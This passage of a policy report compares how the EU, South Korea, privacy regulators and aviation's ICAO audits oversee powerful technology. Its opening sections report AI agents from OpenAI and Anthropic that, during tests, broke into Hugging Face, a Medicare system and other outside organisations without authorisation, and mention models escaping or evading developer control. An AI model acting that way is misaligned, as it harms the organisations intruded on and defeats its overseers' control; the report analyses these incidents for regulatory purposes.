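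The summer's agent incidents made the first set politically important. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). On 14 October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating the two companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying the Euronews story (*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

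The investigation may have been more modest at that point than the headlines implied. In Dublin, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of the August letters. In November she told Portuguese reporters that those letters had gone to all the leading AI companies. She said specific questions about the incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which affected Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed since.

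Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were taking part in tests. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

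The text offers support for both sides. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these break-ins. A company could also argue that a model's escape does not put it on the market. The answer may differ between models, because companies sometimes test new versions of products they already sell. If the companies won in court, the Act would barely cover purely internal models.

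By late November the Commission had announced no evaluation, corrective measure or fine. All the companies had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission did not have complete information, even though developers must report serious incidents to it. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The Medicare intrusion supports her view, since OpenAI took 54 days to discover it.

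### South Korea's law

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the study to have written its own binding rules that define powerful models and impose duties to assess and test them. The rules are in the Framework Act of 2025 and a decree of January 2026, and they apply to "AI business operators", which include both companies that develop AI and those that deploy it.

The Korean rules cover fewer models than the European ones. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut this. Korea sets the threshold at 10^26 and adds conditions about whether the model is state of the art and how severe its effects could be, and a model must meet all three. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's stricter duties, unless its developer rebutted the presumption, but not Korea's.

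A small regulator would probably find the European design easier to use. Officials can start from one number and leave the developer to argue for an exception, whereas two of the three Korean conditions require technical judgement before the duties apply.

Korea's rules mention critical infrastructure, public health, financial stability and fundamental rights, but not loss of control over AI or help with making weapons of mass destruction. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Korean law requires developers to carry out evaluations. They say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty to do so, but in their detailed findings they say that Article 30 of the Korean Act does. Either way, they find that only the EU connects an assessment to enforceable follow-up.

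### Powers without experts

Schwab and colleagues argue that most of these governments lack authority, not capability. Of the eleven evaluation bodies, only the EU's can act on its findings, so the obvious remedy is to give the other ten legal powers.

Britain fits this argument well because it has skilled testers who cannot compel anyone. The study does not show whether the others fit it too, because it recorded each body's powers but not its staff, budget or skills. A law ordering Anthropic to hand over Mythos would not help a body that has nobody able to test it.

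The EU has had these powers since August, so its experience is the best available evidence on whether they work without enough experts. In 2024 the Commission planned an AI Office of more than 140 people, according to Prompt Media's *UE înființează Oficiul pentru IA* (2024). The planned staff included lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and only one of the office's five units was to specialise in the safety of very capable models.

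Some of the office's work requires no knowledge of AI. Officials can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data and met its deadlines, and they can compare its list of incidents with news reports. It is much harder to judge whether the safeguards OpenAI added after the Hugging Face incident would prevent another escape. An official who can't understand the company's answer can only accept it or ask another question, and neither gives the Commission grounds for an order that would survive an appeal.

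Still, a formal request can be useful even to officials who do not fully understand the reply. It puts the company's claims in writing, and the company can be fined if they are misleading. If a researcher, a former employee or a foreign institute later shows that a claim was false, the regulator can punish the company without working out how dangerous the model is. This depends on somebody outside the company finding out, as happened with OpenAI's agents on the German wiki.

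The Commission can also appoint outside evaluators, and its scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers. Several campaign groups and researchers think this isn't enough. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their open letter to European leaders, in which they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored.

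National authorities cannot fill this gap, because only the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. These authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. Since 2 December, they have also shared responsibility with the AI Office for enforcing a ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

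It is unclear how many of the 27 member states have designated and staffed these authorities. The Act gave them until 2 August 2025. Almost a year after that deadline, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. According to Legal 500, the amending law cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason, so several states must have been late. A count of designations would reveal little, since a government can designate an existing regulator without hiring anyone. The Act also requires member states to report every two years on their authorities' money and staff, and those reports would be a better guide.

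### Should middle powers regulate developers at all?

Anton Leicht, who writes about the AI strategies of middle powers, thinks they should stop trying to constrain frontier developers and instead regulate how people deploy AI within their borders. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his case, Europe has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and enforcing it against American companies is politically risky. International agreements won't bind the US government either, because it regards control over its AI industry as a vital interest. Europe's earlier technology rules spread abroad partly because fewer politicians elsewhere were paying attention than are now.

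Leicht's case also rests on how much these countries need advanced AI. *Import Imperatives* argues that firms, public services and armed forces with second-rate AI will lose out to rivals with better models, so a government that drives a developer away harms its own economy first. Leicht wants governments to negotiate long-term agreements with developers that guarantee supply instead, and he warns against burdening foreign models to protect a weaker domestic company.

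One reply is that developers need customers too. Leicht concedes in *The Awareness Gap* that if much of the world slowed the spread of AI through regulation, developers would lose revenue and investors would become less ambitious. He regards that as a danger, but it means that many countries acting together would have some leverage. The European market was evidently valuable enough for developers to sign the Code of Practice and reply to the Commission's letters. Both steps demand little of a developer, however, and no regulator has yet tested whether one would change or withdraw a valuable model to stay in Europe.

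If companies can't limit their compliance to Europe, smaller countries benefit from European rules without having to enforce them. Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing views on whether companies can. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Iradukunda counters that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost more than following the code worldwide. Christoph could be right about duties such as summarizing training data, and Iradukunda about safeguards built into the model.

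Procurement is a more modest form of leverage, and Leicht has less reason to object to it. A government that buys AI can ask for evidence without passing a law. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires suppliers to fill in check sheets, with verification before release and after any major update to the model. It binds only companies that sell to the government. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that people who receive ministry guidance take it to mean "obey", so the guideline may have more influence than its legal status suggests.

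Leicht distinguishes conditions that require the same evidence from every supplier from those that favour domestic companies, which he opposes as a step towards protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found no example of favouritism in the documents they studied. The supply agreements Leicht recommends could also include evidence conditions. The finance ministry might insist on notice before the developer changes the model or loosens a safeguard, which would solve a problem that the ministry can't solve by regulating banks. A small country could find that the developer would rather lose the contract than accept such conditions, so it would do better to agree the same terms with several larger buyers. The country would also need somebody who can tell a good check sheet from a bad one.

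These governments are mostly doing what Leicht advises already. Most of the provisions in the study apply to people who use, buy or host AI, and few apply to the companies that build it. But rules on deployment would not have helped Australia with the Medicare intrusion, because nobody in Australia had deployed the agent. To hold someone responsible, Australia would have needed a law that binds the developer directly, or an older law that protects computers and personal data no matter who the intruder is.

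## How far do data protection authorities fill the gap?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any company that offers a service to people in the Union, wherever the company is based. Developers process personal data when they train a model on text from the internet, and again when someone asks a chatbot about a rash or a debt. The public bodies that enforce laws like the GDPR, called data protection authorities, can therefore question developers under existing law, without waiting for an AI act.

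The GDPR also lets an authority stop a company from using people's data, or fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. That ceiling is higher than the one the AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models. Most countries already have a privacy authority with investigators and a procedure for opening a case. Governments often rely on existing bodies in this way. Four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

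### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. OpenAI contacted 440 people in Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about the bug in the press and opened an inquiry. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there.

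The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, its final decision in the case, lists the original concerns that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about real people, and did not check users' ages. On 11 April 2023 the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met nine conditions, including a privacy notice, a way to object to training, and an age check. OpenAI said on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and the Garante let the service return, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

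The Garante relied on OpenAI's answers to two sets of questions, sent in April and October 2023, and did not test the model itself. OpenAI said that more than 99 percent of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources, and that it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needed it to learn how language works. Some questions were technical, such as whether OpenAI used entity detection, software that picks out names, places and dates, to find personal data in its training text. OpenAI referred the Garante to an earlier answer about general safeguards. The officials knew what to ask, but they had no way to check the reply against the model or its training data.

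Their main legal finding, that OpenAI had not identified its legal basis in time, needed no such check. A company must identify that basis before it starts processing data, and ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. The first draft of OpenAI's impact assessment was dated 24 February 2023, and its analysis of its "legitimate interest" in the data was undated. A lawyer could establish the finding from these two documents and the launch date. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had begun as a research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans had taken it up as a service.

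In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company active in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main or only European establishment. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its main establishment there in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had formally begun proceedings. The court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

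The Garante had argued that it could keep the infringements that had already ended and send Ireland only those still continuing. The judge rejected this, partly because a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said that changes of establishment arise "mainly" in cases of continuing infringements. She reasoned that "mainly" did not exclude infringements that had ended. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

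*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch, since Ireland had no connection with the company's conduct then. A dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU. On the Roman court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat every pending fine by opening an office there and having it recognised just before the first decision. The judgment is first-instance, so courts elsewhere need not follow it.

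Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations, but by March 2026 no European authority other than Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) contrasts this record with the changes OpenAI made within weeks of the Italian order. Italy's temporary ban came ten days after the bug and achieved much more than the fine, which took 19 months and then failed.

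### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's R1 model became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR.

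The Garante's investigators confirmed that the app had gone from the Apple and Google stores, but they found that the website still worked and existing users could log in. This showed that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) banned the companies, with immediate effect, from processing those people's data. It found that they had failed to cooperate, to explain their legal basis, to appoint a European representative, and to protect data that, according to their own privacy policy, they kept in China. The investigation took two days, and anyone with a phone and a browser could have done the technical part.

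South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took longer and got more from the company. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), the commission contacted DeepSeek by email and found that the service had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to other companies without the users' consent. One recipient was Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean stores on 15 February 2025, though existing users could continue using it.

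The company then supplied documents and changed its service while the inspection continued. Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* reports that DeepSeek let users opt out of training on 17 March, submitted a privacy policy in Korean on 28 March, and blocked new transfers of prompts on 10 April. The original policy had also allowed it to record users' typing rhythms. DeepSeek told investigators that it had written this before deciding what to collect, and that it had never gathered such data. Investigators can observe which servers an app contacts, but it is much harder for them to establish from outside what a company has stored there.

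On 24 April the commission published its findings and recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred. A company that accepts such recommendations within ten days is legally treated as having received a binding order (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April. Christakis and Raj say DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted only some.

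Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj attribute the different outcome in South Korea partly to the country's record of tough enforcement. Its data protection commission has ordered a company to destroy an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. DeepSeek may also have cared more about the Korean market than the Italian one.

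Most countries have less bargaining power than either. In the nine months after R1's release, DeepSeek's downloads grew by 960 percent worldwide. Berlin's authority asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany, but they left it in their stores. Lithuania's authority advised people to be careful with the app, which is about all a small authority can do against a company that ignores it. Even a fully effective ban would cover only the chatbot. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* notes that an organisation that runs one on its own machines sends no data to China.

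### Training data in Ireland and Brazil

In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on European adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September.

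Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) responded to the same Meta plan with an order on 2 July 2024. It suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that allowed such training and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day of non-compliance. It cited an inadequate legal basis, poor information, obstacles to opting out, and the use of children's data. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out the data of under-18s. The ANPD could judge the notice and the form for itself, but only Meta's engineers could readily check whether children's posts had been kept out of a training set.

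One of the main cases of 2026 also concerned Grok. In February the Irish authority opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with the chatbot. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for this processing, assessed the risks beforehand, and designed the service to protect people's data. The images had circulated publicly, so the harm was visible without access to the model. But the authority depends on X for records of what the company tested before it offered the function.

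### When does a model contain personal data?

The Irish authority's dispute with Meta raised the question of whether a model trained on personal data still contains that data. If it does, the GDPR applies to anyone who holds a copy of the model; otherwise, the model counts as anonymous and can circulate freely. Regulators cannot settle this question by inspecting a privacy notice. At the Irish authority's request, the European Data Protection Board answered it in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024.

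The board did not treat all models alike. Under its opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could either extract data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data through ordinary questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods must be judged by considering all the means that the developer or anyone else might reasonably use. The board set no numerical limit for either likelihood.

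Authorities have to decide case by case, using the developer's records of how it chose and cleaned the data, and its tests against known attacks. Two of these attacks show what skills an authority needs:

- In an extraction attack, the tester types the beginning of a document that was probably in the training data and sees whether the model continues with, say, the right telephone number. Anyone with an account can try this.
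- In a membership inference attack, the tester compares how well the model predicts records that were in its training data with how well it predicts similar records that were not. If it does consistently better on the first group, an outsider could use it to find out whether a particular person's record was there. The tester needs machine-learning skills, the model's numerical outputs and a reliable list of what it learned from, which usually only the developer has.

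Here too, a test that finds no leaks is weak evidence that a model won't leak personal data. If 10,000 prompts produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A chatbot that received ten million similar prompts a day would then leak personal data 3,000 times a day. Refusals don't rule out leaks either. OpenAI told the Garante that it had trained its GPT models to decline requests for private information, but a model can contain a telephone number that it usually refuses to reveal.

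The opinion leaves the burden of proof with the developer, which makes the job easier for an authority with few technologists. If the records do not support a claim of anonymity, the authority can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The authority still needs someone who can tell a serious test from a token one. France's authority has an AI department, which was analysing DeepSeek within days of R1's release. An authority's total staff and budget are a poor guide to whether it can judge such tests, because so much of its work is legal.

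### New duties in Brazil and elsewhere

Brazil plans to build its AI regulation around its privacy authority, the ANPD. Under the AI bill that the Senate approved in December 2024, the ANPD would coordinate a national system in which bodies such as the central bank supervise AI in their own fields. In September 2025 the government turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency and provided for 200 specialist posts. The bill had not become law by the end of July 2026, so the government was strengthening the ANPD before it had the new powers.

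The Dutch privacy authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023. The privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea have been among the most forceful with AI companies, but Italy gave the main roles under the AI Act to its digital and cybersecurity agencies, and South Korea put its science ministry in charge of its AI law.

### A base to build on, or a distortion?

Privacy law covers some of the incidents described earlier only by chance. An organisation in the EU that loses personal data must generally notify its authority within 72 hours of discovering the loss, a firmer deadline than most AI rules contain. But this duty falls on whoever holds the data, not on the intruder, so it would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion had it happened in Europe. The rule might not have applied to anyone, because aggregated statistics are usually not personal data.

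Privacy law does almost nothing to address the most serious risks. A model trained only on chemistry papers could help somebody make a weapon without processing anyone's personal data. A model that finds flaws in payments software, or evades its developer's control, might comply with every article of the GDPR. A privacy authority could tell the finance ministry in the first section whether banks may send customer records to the new model, but not whether the developer's safety claim is true.

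Critics fear that countries which put these authorities in charge will come to see AI mainly as a privacy problem. The cases lend this some support. All nine of the Garante's conditions in 2023 concerned notices, people's rights over their data, the legal basis, age checks or publicity. Christakis and Raj add that restricting DeepSeek in Europe may make the continent more dependent on American AI, an effect that a privacy authority has no mandate to weigh. Privacy rules can also hinder testing, as they did for the Kenyan researchers who had to keep their data on local devices.

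The authorities are not the only cause of this bias. Schwab and colleagues found that bans across the twenty jurisdictions they studied target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a model can do, and most of those bans came from other bodies. Many countries would also have no authority to do this work without their privacy regulator. A new agency would need time to learn how to demand documents, meet deadlines and defend an order in court, which privacy regulators do every year.

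These skills are worth building on, but they are investigative, and an authority that takes on AI would need a separate mandate and budget for testing models. Without them, testing would have to compete with the authority's other work. In a review of its work in 2025, the Garante (2026) listed DeepSeek and deepfakes alongside telemarketing, workers' rights, age checks and health records. People complain about unwanted calls every day, but no complaint would prompt an authority to test for a dangerous ability that a model has not yet used.

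## How does aviation deal with states whose safety regulators are weak?

Nearly every country has an aviation regulator, but many of these regulators have too few experts. This affects other countries too, because an aircraft certified in one country will land in many others. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, a state must accept the airworthiness certificates and pilot licences issued by another state, as long as the requirements behind them meet an agreed minimum. Officials in Paris therefore rely on a foreign airliner's home regulator instead of examining every aircraft from scratch. If that regulator can't check an airline's maintenance, that airline's passengers are at risk wherever it flies.

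The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards. Since 1999 it has also audited states to find out whether their regulators can apply those standards. ICAO doesn't audit airlines or airports, because that is the national regulator's job.

### The questions and the score

According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, auditors worked from a list of 790 "protocol questions" between 2022 and 2024. The questions cover eight areas, including pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" that ICAO considers necessary for any safety oversight system. Five elements concern what a state has set up, such as laws and training, and three concern whether it uses them.

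The score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is the percentage of applicable questions that the country answers satisfactorily. Suppose a country builds no aircraft, so 90 of the 790 questions don't apply to it. If the auditors are satisfied with 455 of the remaining 700 answers, the country scores 455/700, or 65 percent. Every question counts equally, so if the regulator then writes procedures that satisfy another 35 questions, the score rises to 70 percent, even if its inspectors visit no more airlines than before.

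The table gives the average scores of the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, staff and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | An authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
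| 4. Qualified technical staff | Minimum qualifications, training and training records | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before a pilot or airline may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of those who hold licences and certificates | 58.6% | 63.1% |
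| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Action to fix the problems that inspectors find | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The overall average at the end of 2024 was 68.67 percent, although a paper ICAO (2025) prepared for its Assembly gives 67.71 percent for the same date. In July 2026, ICAO put the average for 2025 at 69 percent and again named qualified technical staff as one of the three weakest elements.

The 63.2 percent for qualified staff measures whether states set qualifications and train people properly, not how many posts regulators have filled. ICAO reports that 45 percent of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because airlines and other employers pay more. AI institutes have the same difficulty competing with frontier labs for staff, and the pay gap is far wider than in aviation.

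States differ widely. Oman scored 60.47 percent in 2020 and later reached 95.95 percent, the fifth-highest score in the world, according to Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures*. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen. Since several of these countries are very poor or at war, the world average probably somewhat overstates the quality of oversight.

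### From a finding to a correction

Before an audit, the state sends ICAO information about its airlines, airports and regulator, and ICAO uses this to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. If the auditors can't find enough evidence that the state meets a requirement, they issue a finding. The state then draws up a corrective action plan, and ICAO closes the finding only after verifying that the state has fixed the problem. ICAO can check a new law or manual from its headquarters, but it generally has to send a team to see whether inspections are taking place.

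In 2013 ICAO moved to continuous monitoring, in which it collects information between audits and chooses which states to visit based on risk. It can also send a state a mandatory information request. If the state gives no answer or an incomplete one, ICAO can issue a finding without visiting.

Even so, visits are rare. ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, reports 20 activities and seven postponements in 2025. At that rate, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once. Auditors issued 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. A score from eight years ago may be out of date if the regulator's best inspectors have since left. Serkan Simitcioglu, who runs the programme, told the newsletter there was "a clear need to explore" an age limit for audit results.

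ICAO borrows many of its auditors from national regulators. Between 2022 and 2024, 31 states, including Chad, Togo and San Marino, lent experts for short periods. A small regulator that lends an inspector loses them for a few weeks, but the inspector comes back having seen how another country does the job.

The most serious result of an audit is a "significant safety concern". ICAO raises one when a state lets an operator, such as an airline, continue without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. At the end of 2024, nine concerns remained unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Russia designs and builds airliners, so a shortage of engineers can't be the only reason a state ends up on this list.

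### What gives an audit force

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but it gives the details of a significant safety concern to all its members, which can restrict flights themselves. The United States and the European Union do this most systematically, using their own assessments as well as ICAO's.

A foreign airline that wants to fly to the United States needs a permit from the Department of Transportation. The department first asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether the airline's home regulator is competent. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* rates the country's oversight against ICAO standards, usually after a visit. If the country meets the standards (Category 1), its airlines can fly to the United States and sell seats jointly with American airlines without limit. If it doesn't (Category 2), its airlines can keep their existing American routes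 but can't add any or start selling seats jointly with American airlines. These restrictions apply even to well-run airlines, which gives them a strong reason to lobby their government for a better regulator.

The European Commission publishes a list of airlines that may not fly to the EU. It can ban a single airline or every airline that a particular regulator has certified. In 2007 it banned all Indonesian airlines. It readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, in 2009 and took the last of the others off the list in 2018. Unlike the American rating, the European list can therefore make an exception for a good airline whose national regulator is weak.

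The FAA withdrew India's Category 1 rating on 31 January 2014, mainly because the Indian regulator had too few qualified inspectors. Eleven days earlier, the Indian cabinet had approved the hiring of 75 more full-time inspectors, but the regulator still had to recruit and train them. Air India and Jet Airways could not add American routes until the FAA restored the rating in April 2015.

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious faults in how its Department of Civil Aviation certified airlines. In March, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in June ICAO published a significant safety concern. Thailand replaced the department with a new authority and hired the consulting arm of Britain's aviation regulator to help recertify its airlines. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, about 28 months after publishing it.

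The FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 in December 2015 and did not restore its rating until April 2025. In the same month as the downgrade, the European Commission decided not to ban any Thai airline. Two capable authorities thus responded differently to the same weak regulator. Thai Airways had already given up its last American route, so the downgrade did less damage than India's had, which may be one reason Thailand took so long to regain its rating.

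Both countries had money, a large aviation industry and airlines that wanted to grow. Such sanctions have much less effect on a state whose airlines fly only at home or to neighbouring countries. Under a 2013 policy change, the FAA removes a country from its ratings list if the country's airlines have had no American flights or joint ticketing for four years and its regulator has had no significant dealings with the FAA.

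The assessors can also be unclear about what they require. In August 2024 the FAA suspended a two-year-old change to its rating policy, citing confusion among those affected, as Aviation Week (2024) reported.

### Sharing inspectors

States that can't afford a full team of specialists can delegate some of the work to a regional safety oversight organisation. The island of Grenada, for example, has too few aircraft to keep a specialist in every field busy, but a team that serves six islands can employ one in each. The East African Community and a group of Pacific island states each have such an organisation.

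States that delegate to a regional organisation remain legally responsible for safety. ICAO says they still need enough staff to deal with that organisation and process the information it provides. Cohen and Levinthal similarly argue that an organisation needs its own knowledge to use what others know.

Sharing a regulator doesn't guarantee good oversight. Six Caribbean states, including Grenada, Dominica and St Lucia, share the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) put it in Category 2, a poor rating that restricted the airlines of all six. Bangladesh, with about 170 million people, was also in Category 2, while Cabo Verde, with about half a million, was in Category 1. A very small country can evidently run a competent regulator on its own, at least for the few airlines it has.

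ICAO now assesses the regional organisations too, so that their members know how far to trust them. These assessments are voluntary, and the regional organisation pays for them. The first under the current method, in October 2024, covered the East African agency's general arrangements and its work on airworthiness. ICAO had carried out three pilot assessments before the pandemic, in Central America, West Africa and the Pacific. With so few assessments, there is little evidence of how well pooled inspectors perform compared with national ones.

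### Do higher scores mean fewer crashes?

ICAO argues that the audits have helped make flying safer. It applied the lowest annual fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to the heavier traffic since then, and found that there had been far fewer crashes than that rate would have produced. But aircraft, cockpit warning systems and pilot training also improved over those years, and ICAO credits better technology as well as audits. The comparison also doesn't separate high-scoring states from low-scoring ones, so it can't show whether better scores go with fewer accidents.

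Fatal accidents are now so rare that a country's record is almost useless for judging its regulator. ICAO counted four worldwide in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would expect one about every 91 years. If weak oversight tripled the risk, it would still expect only one every 30 years, so ten years without a fatal accident would be very little evidence of good oversight. Deaths are an even noisier measure. They rose from 296 to 387 in 2025, although fatal accidents fell from ten to four, because one accident killed 260 people.

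A study that combined many countries over many years could do better, but it would have to separate the effect of oversight from the effects of national wealth, older aircraft, bad weather and mountains. Wealth is especially hard to separate because a rich country can afford both good inspectors and new planes.

Critics also say that the audits reward paperwork, and ICAO's figures give them some support. From 2014 to 2024, the average score for the five audit elements that cover setting up an oversight system rose by 9.6 points, while the average for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues rose by only 3.7. In 2024, states in West and Central Africa scored 82.6 percent for legislation, almost as high as the 84.5 percent in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. But they scored only 35.7 percent for resolving safety issues, about half the European and North Atlantic figure.

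The laws may still have been worthwhile despite the gap. An inspector needs the legal right to enter a hangar before inspecting it, so a state that starts with very little will improve its laws before its inspections. ICAO's process for closing findings also favours documents, because ICAO can approve documents without sending anyone.

In 2018 an expert group advised ICAO to revise its audit questions so that together they reflected what states could do in practice (*Recommendations Made by the Group of Experts*). ICAO now calculates a separate score for the three elements that concern practice. This score is more useful than the overall average for comparing countries. In 2026 ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to assess how regulators oversee companies' safety management and to tell whether a process exists only on paper.

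### How far the comparison with AI goes

An audit of AI regulators could reuse ICAO's questions about laws, budgets, training and access to records with few changes. An auditor could ask whether officials are allowed to demand documents from a developer, how many of them have run an evaluation, and what they did about the last problem they found. An outsider could check the answers without testing a model, and the results would be far more informative than the readiness indices described earlier.

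ICAO's second element, detailed rules that match an international standard, would be much harder to copy for AI. An aviation inspector can compare an airline's maintenance records with requirements that all 193 members have had a chance to discuss. The AI testing institutes have agreed on some good practices for evaluations, but not on which results make a model safe enough to release. An auditor could therefore check whether a regulator had read a developer's safety report, but not whether the regulator was right to accept it.

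Most aviation regulators also don't have to do the hardest technical work. A country that buys Boeing or Airbus aircraft relies largely on the FAA or the EU's aviation safety agency, which approves the design before any airline can use it. Most countries design no aircraft, so ICAO marks its questions on design as not applicable to them. Their inspectors concentrate on local airlines, pilots and maintenance. Similarly, a bank supervisor could concentrate on how banks use an AI model if a capable authority had already approved it.

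No government certifies frontier models. Britain only tests them, and the EU can withdraw a model but doesn't approve it before sale. A government that did certify models would also have to make developers report each significant change, as aircraft manufacturers must.

Relying on a capable regulator also carries risks. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China, Indonesia and the EU grounded the plane before the FAA did. Two similar crashes were reason enough to act without repeating the certification. Similarly, a finance ministry that can't test an AI model could still suspend banks' use of it after a serious incident.

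Aviation differs from frontier AI mainly in which countries create the danger. A weak aviation regulator endangers foreigners because its own airlines fly abroad, and other governments can respond by keeping those airlines out. With frontier models, much of the danger comes from the United States and China. An AI equivalent of ICAO's audits would therefore have to begin with how those two governments supervise their developers, and both would have to agree to it. The countries most at risk would also have little leverage. Japan and America had leverage over Thailand because it wanted to fly there, but Kenya or Peru could only restrict sales in its own market, and its banks may need the model more than the developer needs their business.

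## How do countries new to nuclear power build a regulator?

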